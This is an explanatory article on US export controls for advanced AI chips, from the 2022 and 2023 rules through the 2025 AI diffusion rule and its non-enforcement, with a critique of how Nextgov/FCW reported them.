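# Nextgov/FCW reporting on AI chip export controls and the AI diffusion rule

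## The outlet and the first chip controls, 2022 to 2024

Nextgov/FCW is a trade news outlet that covers technology in the US federal government. Its coverage includes the Commerce Department's controls on advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models. The department first restricted sales of these chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions in October 2023. In January 2025 it extended licensing worldwide under the AI diffusion rule, which the next administration dropped that May. Another rule, in November 2026, targeted Chinese companies that use chips in other countries' data centers. Most of the terms and measurements in the later rules come from the first two rounds, so the later rules are hard to understand without them.

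### The outlet

Nextgov/FCW was formed by merging two publications. FCW started in 1987 as a print weekly on the business of federal IT, and Nextgov started in 2008 with a focus on new technology in government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *About* page. The two competed until September 2021, when the publisher GovExec bought 1105 Media's public sector business, including FCW, as Washington Technology reported in *NextGov, FCW to combine editorial operations* (2023). For the next year and a half, Nextgov covered emerging technology and FCW covered procurement and policy. Their editors then ended this split. In *Combining FCW and Nextgov*, Konkel, Mazmanian and Schneider (2023) told readers that federal projects now mix technology, policy, procurement and politics, and that coverage had to do the same.

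GovExec sells marketing services to some of the people it reports for. When GovExec (2024) announced Jessie Bur as executive editor of Nextgov/FCW and of Route Fifty, its publication on state and local government, it described itself as a "sales and marketing intelligence company and news organization for government leaders and contractors." The typical reader is therefore an official who buys technology or a vendor who sells it, and probably already knows how federal rules are made. The summary line on Dille (2026), *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, uses the term "interim final rule" without explaining it.

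Grace Dille has the byline on that November 2026 story. Nextgov/FCW's *Contact Us* page lists four staff reporters (Natalie Alms, David DiMolfetta, Edward Graham and Alexandra Kelley) but doesn't list a beat for any of them. Readers can follow the outlet's coverage of chip controls from May 2025, when it reported the end of the diffusion rule in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). The 2022 round of controls came before the merger and the 2023 round came after it. The fullest guides to both rounds are the rule texts and the detailed accounts by lawyers, analysts and specialist reporters.

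### How an export control works

The controls require a license to sell certain chips to China rather than banning the sales outright. How strict the policy is therefore depends on which chips need a license and how officials judge the applications.

These officials work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" goods, which are civilian goods that also have military uses. The regulations include the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a short code and a technical description. A company selling a chip compares the chip's specifications with these entries. If one fits, the company checks whether that entry requires a license for the destination. If it does and no exception covers the sale, the company applies to BIS for a license. A chip that fits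 no restricted entry can usually be exported without a license, unless the buyer is on the Entity List (a register of named foreign firms and institutes) or the seller knows that the chip is going to a prohibited use.

BIS then judges the application under a published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS rejects the application unless the applicant can justify an exception. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that BIS applied a presumption of denial to high-performance AI chips bound for China until January 2026, when it moved to case-by-case review with strict conditions. That opened the way to sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The H200 still needed a license, but BIS was now more likely to grant one, a change that the control list alone does not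 show.

BIS can also act without a public rule. In August 2022, Biden administration officials privately told Nvidia that two of its flagship AI chips, the A100 and the H100, now needed licenses, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A company filing made the order public. On September 16, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough. The general rule came three weeks later.

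BIS issued the October 2022 rule as an interim final rule, which lets an agency put a rule into effect before collecting comments. Ordinarily, an agency first publishes a proposal and collects comments on it. Parts of the rule took effect on October 7, the day BIS released it, and others on October 12 and 21, while the public had until December 12 to comment, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish the text until October 13. BIS cited the urgency of countering China as its reason for moving quickly and for not using the separate procedure Congress had created for "emerging and foundational" technologies, according to *New Export Control Rules Target China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Moving quickly also gives buyers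 less time to stockpile.

### Why chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and hardware. In ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo*, Jordan Schneider argues that hardware gives liberal democracies their best chance of a lasting advantage over China, but that they can keep it only through aggressive government intervention. Hardware is easier to control than algorithms because a chip is a physical object with a maker, a shipper and a buyer, and officials can count it, while an algorithm can be emailed abroad. Researchers use the term compute governance for the general idea that whoever controls computing power has some control over who builds and runs advanced AI.

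The small number of suppliers matters at least as much. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, names a handful of firms at each stage of the supply chain: ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan for lithography, Lam Research and Applied Materials of the United States for other process tools, KLA for inspection, and Cymer for light sources. The United States cut off the chips first, then the machinery and software for making chips, then the components for building the machinery. It could also reach foreign factories, because the 2022 rule expanded what Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* lists as "foreign direct product rules." These extend US licensing to goods that foreign companies make abroad with US technology, including those made by TSMC, the Taiwanese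 manufacturer of Nvidia's processors.

But chips are also small (generally smaller than a postage stamp, according to GAO, Congress's audit office), and an approved buyer can pass them on to a forbidden one, which export officials call diversion. People in China can also use chips located elsewhere over a network connection. Another objection is that controls push China to build its own chip industry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* dates China's policy of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030 to 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule. This weakens the objection, but the controls may still have increased the effort and money behind that policy.

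### October 2022: two limits, and a chip had to reach both

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), that the rule aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips "used in military applications." The rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), links this aim to "military-civil fusion," the Chinese strategy of putting civilian technology to military use.

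Yet the license requirement applied to every buyer in China. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that earlier controls had stopped direct sales to the Chinese military, but shell companies kept buying for it. The National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, built world-leading supercomputers with Intel Xeon chips that it was not supposed to have. A ban limited to military customers does little if sellers cannot tell a civilian customer from a front. The wider rule also cut off a great deal of ordinary commerce with Chinese technology companies.

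For chips, BIS wrote a new control-list entry, 3A090, with two technical limits:

- **Processing power.** Take the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, and multiply by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The limit was 4,800. BIS later named this score total processing performance.
- **Link speed.** Add up the rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips, in both directions. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second.

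Multiplying by bit length keeps a manufacturer from changing a chip's score by choosing which precision to report. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 either way. The link limit exists because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle much of the time.

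A chip needed a license only if it reached *both* limits. The A100 did, with a score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, essentially the same processor with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 still scored 4,992, but its links were below the limit, so Nvidia could export it to China without a license.

The same thing happened with the next generation of chips. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that the government had barred the H100 without foreseeing how quickly Nvidia could produce the H800, a slightly less capable version that was legal to sell. BIS took until October 2023 to respond, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of H800s in the meantime, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). Allen's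 criticism seems right about the design of the test, because the H800 kept the H100's full processing power and good engineers can partly program around slower links between chips.

The rest of the rule concerned China's ability to make its own chips. It required licenses for items going to Chinese plants that produced logic chips at 16 to 14 nanometers or below, DRAM at 18 nanometers or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

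### October 2023: density replaces link speed

On October 17, 2023, BIS released two interim final rules, one on chips and one on manufacturing equipment, and a final rule adding names to the Entity List, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the update was "specifically designed to control access to computing power" and would significantly slow China's work on frontier AI, Export Compliance Daily reported. Controlling computing power itself is a broader aim than controlling chips in military applications, though the package's official title still referred to national security.

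BIS dropped the link-speed test. A data center chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license no matter how slow its links were, and this change alone covered the A800.

The agency also added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Under a limit on total performance alone, a company could sell smaller chips and more of them. If Nvidia had cut the A100 in half, each half would score 2,496, far below 4,800, and a customer could buy two. But the A100 measures about 826 square millimeters, so each half would have an area of about 413 and a density of 6.0, the same as the whole chip. Both halves would need a license under the 2023 rule, which requires one for a chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of 5.92 or more.

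BIS also created what Fortune's *Biden's chip war against China is ramping up with new restrictions* (2023) called a "gray zone" below these limits. It covers data center chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that score at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. A seller can notify BIS before shipping such a chip, and the agency then decides whether to require a full license application.

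Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell below the gray zone. By the commonly reported specifications, it performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 at which one branch of the gray zone starts. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the other branch starts.

| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Total processing performance | Performance density | License for China, 2022 rule | License for China, 2023 rule |
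|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No (score too low) | No |

Once BIS stopped testing link speed, Nvidia could restore fast links, and the link-speed column shows that the H20's are faster than the A100's. The H20's raw computing score is only about 15 percent of the H100's, which is a serious handicap for training. But neither measure accounts for memory, and how well a chip runs a finished model often depends on how fast it reads its memory, which the H20 does quickly. The 2023 limits therefore restricted training much more than running finished models.

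By December 2023 Washington was already scrutinizing Nvidia for designing chips for China that fell just below the new limits, VOA (2023) reported. China's foreign ministry, responding to remarks by Raimondo, accused the United States of undermining the rights of Chinese companies and contradicting market principles. In a December 7 report, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee criticized BIS, pointing out that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometer chips despite the controls on equipment.

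In the October 2023 package, BIS also extended the license requirement to several dozen more countries, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the rule by taking delivery at a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The controls covered memory sold separately, but not the memory already built into an H20. Allen testified that the administration had "telegraphed" the restrictions in July, which gave Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, five months to stockpile enough memory to last several years.

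## The AI diffusion rule, January to May 2025

By the end of 2024, a Chinese company needed a license to buy an advanced AI chip almost anywhere in the world, even through a foreign subsidiary, but a Polish or Singaporean company did not. If that company resold its chips to China, it broke the law, but BIS had no application to review beforehand and little way of knowing where the chips had gone. The AI diffusion rule, which BIS released on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, required a license for every destination, with exceptions for buyers BIS trusted and orders it considered too small to matter.

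Most of the rule is about the quantity of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the rule text, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that its earlier controls assumed even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. Its new worry was chip clusters in third countries large enough to train the most advanced AI models.

The rule took effect at once, but sellers did not have to comply until May 15, which was also the deadline for public comments. Data center operators had until January 2026 to meet the strictest security requirements. But companies could use some of the new exceptions immediately, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

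### Three groups of countries

BIS listed 18 partners alongside the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. It chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and whose companies would, in its view, use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. A company could keep buying chips without a license if its premises and ultimate parent were both in these places and it signed a one-time promise not to pass the chips to outsiders or rent them enough computing power to train the most advanced models.

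The most restricted group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 of these, including China, Russia and Iran. Nothing changed for them, and BIS kept its presumption of denial.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which was subject to the caps. This group included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf monarchies. The rule put ten of the European Union's 27 members on the partner list and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group.

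### From a cap to a number of chips

BIS set the caps in total processing performance, the score from the 2022 rule. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 graphics processing unit (GPU) performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its score is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The cap for a middle-group country was 790,000,000, equivalent to about 49,899 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 "advanced GPUs".

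The other allowances convert the same way:

| Allowance | Total processing performance | H100s (approximate) | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | One buyer, per calendar year |
| Country cap | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | All buyers in a country who need licenses, 2025 to 2027 |
| Country cap, doubled | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | The same buyers, if their government gives assurances |
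| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | One company in one country |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 | One company in one country |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | One company in one country |

These limits apply to the total number of chips in place and do not reset quarterly or annually, except that the small-order exemption resets every January. Chips that fail or that the owner resells no longer count.

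The figure of 50,000 holds only for the H100 and chips with the same score. The same cap would cover about 158,000 of the older A100s, but about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which score roughly 36,000 each. A fixed cap therefore allowed the same amount of computing but fewer chips with each new generation.

BIS wrote that the caps would let middle-group countries develop "any AI models short of the frontier." The rule treats a model as advanced once its training takes 10^26 operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 percent of that rate, the 1,700 H100s allowed under the small-order exemption would need almost five years to reach 10^26, so the exemption was safely below the frontier. The 50,000 allowed under the country cap would need about two months. The cap kept frontier training out of reach only if many buyers shared it, or if the frontier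 moved well beyond 10^26, as BIS expected.

### Validated end users

A data center operator that wanted more could apply to become a validated end user, a status that BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024 and that the new rule split into two categories.

A company from any country outside the embargoed group could become a *national* validated end user. Each approval covered one country and carried the allowance in the table, rising to about 320,000 H100s in 2027. BIS aimed to keep these companies about 12 months behind the largest training clusters. Given that lag, its schedule implies that BIS expected the leading developers to have clusters of about 270,000 H100s by the end of 2025.

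A *universal* validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or a partner country. One approval let it build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group, with limits. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), such a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its computing power in the United States and partner countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country elsewhere. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, a US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could put up to 250,000 in the middle group, with no more than 70,000 in any one country, such as India.

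Both kinds of operator had to ensure that their data centers met the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services, with an outside audit every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a short enough round trip shows that the chip is near the server.

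Defense One, a defense news site from Nextgov/FCW's publisher, GovExec, summarized these provisions in *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025). Its numbers match the rule, but some of its descriptions are wrong or incomplete. It says that universal validated end users may deploy up to 7 percent of "global AI capacity," but the rule limits them to 7 percent of their own computing power in any one middle-group country. It presents the 1,700-chip exemption as a limit on each order, when it is a yearly limit on each buyer across all sellers. It also says that a trusted company may buy 320,000 chips over two years, without adding that the figure applies separately in each country where BIS has approved the company, so a company approved in three countries could have 960,000.

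### One buyer in Warsaw

Imagine a Polish cloud company with its headquarters in Warsaw. Before the rule, it could buy H100s without a US license.

A buyer in Poland wants 1,500 H100s in 2025. Their combined score is about 23.7 million, under the 26.9 million exemption, so the buyer needs no license and the chips don't count against Poland's cap. The buyer must purchase directly from the exporter, since the exemption does not cover sales through distributors, and certify that the purchase keeps it under its yearly limit. The seller must notify BIS before shipping, as with any shipment above roughly 200 H100s.

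The next year the company orders 10,000 more. The seller now needs a license and has to attach a purchase order, which stops companies from reserving part of the cap for sales that may never happen. The order would use a fifth of Poland's three-year allowance. If enough of the allowance is left, BIS presumes approval. But if other Polish buyers have already taken 45,000 H100s, only about 4,900 are left, and BIS reviews anything beyond that under a policy of denial.

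At this point the company depends partly on its government, because Poland could have its cap doubled by giving Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described these arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States. The rule included a list for countries that had made such arrangements, but the list was empty when BIS published the rule.

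The company could instead apply for national validated status. If it succeeded in early 2026, it could hold about 120,000 H100s in Poland, and its later purchases would no longer count against the country's cap. BIS gives a nearly identical example in its FAQ. The rule is less clear about whether the Polish government would have to sign an agreement first. Under one passage, BIS "may" seek assurances from the government before granting the status, but under another, a government-to-government arrangement is a condition of eligibility.

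Even then, a validated end user would need permission to train a model in a middle-group country if the weight controls covered that model, or to rent its chips to a middle-group company for such training. Our Polish company might own 120,000 H100s and still need permission to train an unpublished frontier model on them, though it could freely run finished models and sell access to them.

### The control on model weights

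In the same rule, BIS placed model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under export control for the first time. Chip controls do little if someone can copy a finished model, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS required a license to export the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, with a presumption of denial for recipients outside the partner list. The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips made with US technology.

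BIS used the number of operations needed to train a model as a proxy for its capability. Developers set this number before training starts, so it is easy to check, and more computing generally produces a better model. The measure is rough because a more efficient training method can produce a better model with fewer operations. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

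The rule exempted published model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could also train a published model further without making it subject to the controls, using up to 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations in its original training, whichever was higher.

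A second exemption covered any unpublished model less capable than the best published one, on the reasoning that nobody would bother to steal it. The threshold would therefore rise each time a stronger model was published, whoever published it, and the control would lapse for every unpublished model that fell behind. A Chinese company could have loosened the American control by releasing a good enough model.

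US and partner-country companies could still keep controlled weights in the middle group of countries, in facilities that met the security standards. Under those standards, if a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, the operator had to narrow it to a closely reviewed interface. For a one-terabyte file, that speed is only about 63 kilobytes per second.

### The case for the rule

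In presenting the rule, a senior White House official told reporters that estimates put American models six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that "every minute counts," Defense One reported. On that view, even a temporary control could be worthwhile, because holding a rival back for a year at the right moment could matter a great deal if AI is about to become much more powerful. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries.

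The other main argument for the rule was smuggling. BIS pointed to public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was needed. It had already closed that route in 2023, at least on paper, but a license requirement in one country gives smugglers a reason to move to another. The Republican-led House select committee on China had made a similar point in a letter of January 2, eleven days before the release, that called for a global response to diversion. The basic idea of the rule therefore had support in both parties, whatever Republicans later thought of the caps.

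Officials also presented the rule as relief for small buyers. The White House official said some countries had waited a long time for licenses, "whether that's 64 chips or, you know, 2,000 chips," and that the rule would remove the requirement for smaller orders. It did so for 64 chips, but 2,000 H100s score 31.7 million, which is over the yearly limit. The exemption also helped only buyers in countries where licenses were already required, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers in Poland or Portugal had not needed licenses, so even using the exemption meant new paperwork for them.

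### The case against it

Nvidia, which had the most to lose from the caps, attacked the rule on the day it came out. In a blog post that Defense One quoted, the company called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review," and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes." The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for large technology companies, had urged the administration beforehand not to rush out a rule that could hand foreign markets to competitors. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the law firm's account of the rule, described BIS as "unfazed" by such warnings.

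The complaint about haste is partly fair. BIS again issued an interim final rule rather than a proposal, and it left a new administration to carry out a policy that administration had not helped write. BIS said it had spent a year on the question with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also pointed to the 120 days for comments, which she called "extraordinary." The delay did give her successor time to change the rule before anyone had to comply with it, but it did not address Nvidia's point that the companies had been shut out of the drafting.

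Republican senators took up the case against the rule in the spring, after the change of administration, and added the diplomatic objection that it treated friendly countries as second-class. The country list supports their objection. BIS gave every middle-group country the same default cap, so Israel and Poland got no more than countries with no security ties to Washington, and India, with 1.4 billion people, got no more than Malta. Officials could reply that a government could double its country's cap by making an agreement. They saw the inconvenience as useful because it gave buyers and governments a reason to accept American security terms. A government that already considered itself an ally might reasonably have asked why it had to bargain.

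The administration responded to concerns about lost sales by saying that most trade would continue. Partner countries faced no caps, small orders were exempt, and validated operators could buy far more than 50,000 chips. BIS also let companies keep selling gaming and other consumer chips without a license to countries outside the embargoed group. It expected the rule to add only about 800 filings. But that estimate covers paperwork, and the companies were more worried about orders that BIS would refuse or that customers would never place.

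The underlying disagreement was about what a buyer would do after BIS turned it down. The administration expected the buyer to wait, improve its security and apply for validated status, because American chips were by far the best available. Critics expected it to buy from China. If the critics were right, the caps would reduce American companies' sales and help Huawei find customers abroad, and the United States would be unable to monitor the data centers it had wanted to watch.

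One condition for validated status was that an operator show it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in the embargoed countries. A buyer that turned to Huawei while it waited would therefore have damaged its own application. This gave companies that badly wanted Nvidia's chips a strong reason to hold out, but it also gave those that had already given up on getting them a reason not to come back.

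The administration probably had the better argument in the short run. Chinese manufacturers lacked the best equipment and had a large home market that Nvidia could no longer fully supply, so they had few good chips to spare for buyers in Poland or India. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. A data center is a long-term investment, and BIS declined to say what the caps would be after 2027, so a careful buyer would have wanted a second supplier by then.

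On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS had built a public dashboard to show how much of its cap each country had used. The dashboard is dated January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

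## Dropping the rule without a replacement, May 2025 to October 2026

Nextgov/FCW's story on the May 13 announcement, "Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls," reported that the department would publish a replacement "in the future" and was strengthening other chip controls in the meantime. No replacement came for the next eighteen months. The diffusion rule stayed in the regulations, but BIS staff ignored it, and the administration decided chip by chip what China could buy, sometimes during trade talks.

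### The May 2025 story and the documents behind it

Everyone the outlet quoted was glad the rule was dropped. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, called it "ill-conceived and counterproductive." Nvidia predicted new jobs and a smaller trade deficit. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told a Senate committee that the country should think about "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion," though he said this left room for guardrails. Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's rival AMD, wanted simple rules that allies could follow.

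Nextgov/FCW quoted no one who defended the rule, so its coverage left out the argument about smuggling. Nvidia, Altman and Su made their remarks in the week before the announcement, when none of them could have read the final release. The outlet also dates Altman's testimony to May 9, but the Senate Commerce Committee held the hearing on May 8.

The headline went further than BIS's own statements. BIS published two versions of its release, which GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) compares. In a PDF dated May 12, BIS wrote that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, and on a web page dated May 13 that it had "announced" one. The web version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), adds that a regulation formalizing the rescission would come later. Only enforcement changed immediately,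 because Kessler had told his officials not to apply the rule.

That instruction covered the whole rule, including the controls on model weights. Nextgov/FCW wrote that the administration's actions "don't touch on some aspects" of the rule and mentioned the weights in the same sentence, so a reader could have thought those controls were still in force. It also described two of the three new guidance documents as forthcoming, but BIS issued all three on May 13, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

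The story reported that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. This accurately reflected BIS's first announcement, and Bloomberg's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) has the same wording. Within days, BIS revised its release to refer only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

The guidance itself had been worded more carefully from the start. US rules forbid anyone to use or trade an item they know was made or shipped in violation of export controls. BIS presumed that this prohibition covered Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D chips, because Huawei had probably needed American software or equipment to produce them. A company could overcome the presumption by confirming with its supplier that BIS had authorized the production, and Akin notes that BIS promised not to pursue anyone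 who obtained a chip only to test it. China's commerce ministry said the new wording had not changed the substance and accused Washington of trying to interfere with Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips inside China, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

### A rule that BIS ignored but did not repeal

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the May announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a quick way to reject it. Commerce replied that it had only started the repeal process, and that the rest of the announcement merely told the public how the department would use its discretion.

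GAO agreed that Congress had no repeal to review yet, because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps and the diffusion rule was still law. But in its decision of May 12, 2026, GAO found that the blanket non-enforcement policy was a rule, because it freed companies from licensing and reporting duties. Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties."

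Little changed in practice. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), two lawyers at Holland & Knight, point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything. But that spring the regulations still contained a worldwide license requirement that BIS had promised not to enforce, and GAO had decided that the promise had not validly taken effect.

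BIS had tried to replace the rule a few months earlier. On February 26, 2026, it sent a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it had withdrawn the draft by March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda for spring 2025 had said the project would rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for American AI technology abroad. The word "portions" suggests that BIS meant to keep some of a rule it had publicly condemned, possibly including some form of worldwide licensing. The blog post said the reason for the withdrawal was unclear and predicted a revised version soon. None had appeared by early June, and BIS formally dropped the worldwide requirement only in November, in a rule that also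 required licenses for five more countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a license?

The unrepealed text caused the most trouble over sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The 2023 rules required a license for these sales. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule moved this requirement from its original section of the regulations to the section with the new worldwide requirement, which BIS then stopped enforcing.

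Suppose that in the summer of 2025 a distributor received an order for Nvidia's Blackwell chips from the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. The section that BIS had written in 2023 no longer covered those chips, and the one that did was part of the diffusion rule, which BIS had said it would not enforce. The distributor could have concluded that it didn't need a license. A more cautious distributor would have doubted that BIS meant to drop a China control that predated the diffusion rule, but BIS had not mentioned that control in its May release.

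BIS settled the question on Sunday, May 31, 2026, after a paper about the loophole circulated in Washington, according to Michael West Media's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip sales to Chinese firms* (2026). BIS wrote in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement still applied, and that its non-enforcement policy had never covered companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. But it also told "bona fide operators of data centers" that the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice," without defining "bona fide."

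Critics took this as a confession. In FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that Commerce had left a loophole open for a year and should now start revoking Chinese companies' access to the chips. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had bought Blackwell chips this way, "very likely at scale." Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap at all, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which was relaying a Bloomberg report. (Tech Times also refers to an 18-month gap, but from the May 2025 announcement to the guidance was just over 12.)

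The officials have a good argument on the law. In January 2026, more than four months before the guidance, BIS had written in a rule on chip sales to China that it was *maintaining* a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' units in other countries. BIS can deny an application only if the seller needs a license, so a careful lawyer who read that passage would have told the Malaysian subsidiary's supplier to apply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig similarly concluded in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that the pause was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

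The critics are probably right about what happened in practice, since BIS would have had little reason to reassure data center operators about chips they already had if it thought every seller had obtained a license. The scale is much less certain. The Reuters report carried by The Standard cites one unnamed industry source who said hundreds of thousands of chips were exported. Burnham points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but data centers were going up there for many customers, not all of them Chinese.

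In September 2025, BIS separately extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but the administration soon agreed to suspend this "affiliates rule" until November 2026, Hansen reported for MeriTalk. Democratic senators asked Trump to reverse the suspension because blacklisted companies could use the year to reorganize their ownership, according to Briefly's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade*, which summarizes a Nextgov story.

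### The H20: restricted in April, approved in July

The administration also changed its mind about sales to China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20, the chip designed to fall just below the 2023 limits, would now need a license "for the indefinite future." Shortly before, *The H20 Problem*, a study from the think tank IFP, had argued that the sales already broke the rules against supplying Chinese supercomputers. The government gave Nvidia much the same reason for the license requirement.

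The H20 restriction lasted about three months. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that Washington had assured him it would grant the licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had been using the restriction as a bargaining tool in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). His explanation is hard to reconcile with the one given in April, because a deal on rare earth minerals did not make the H20 any less likely to end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

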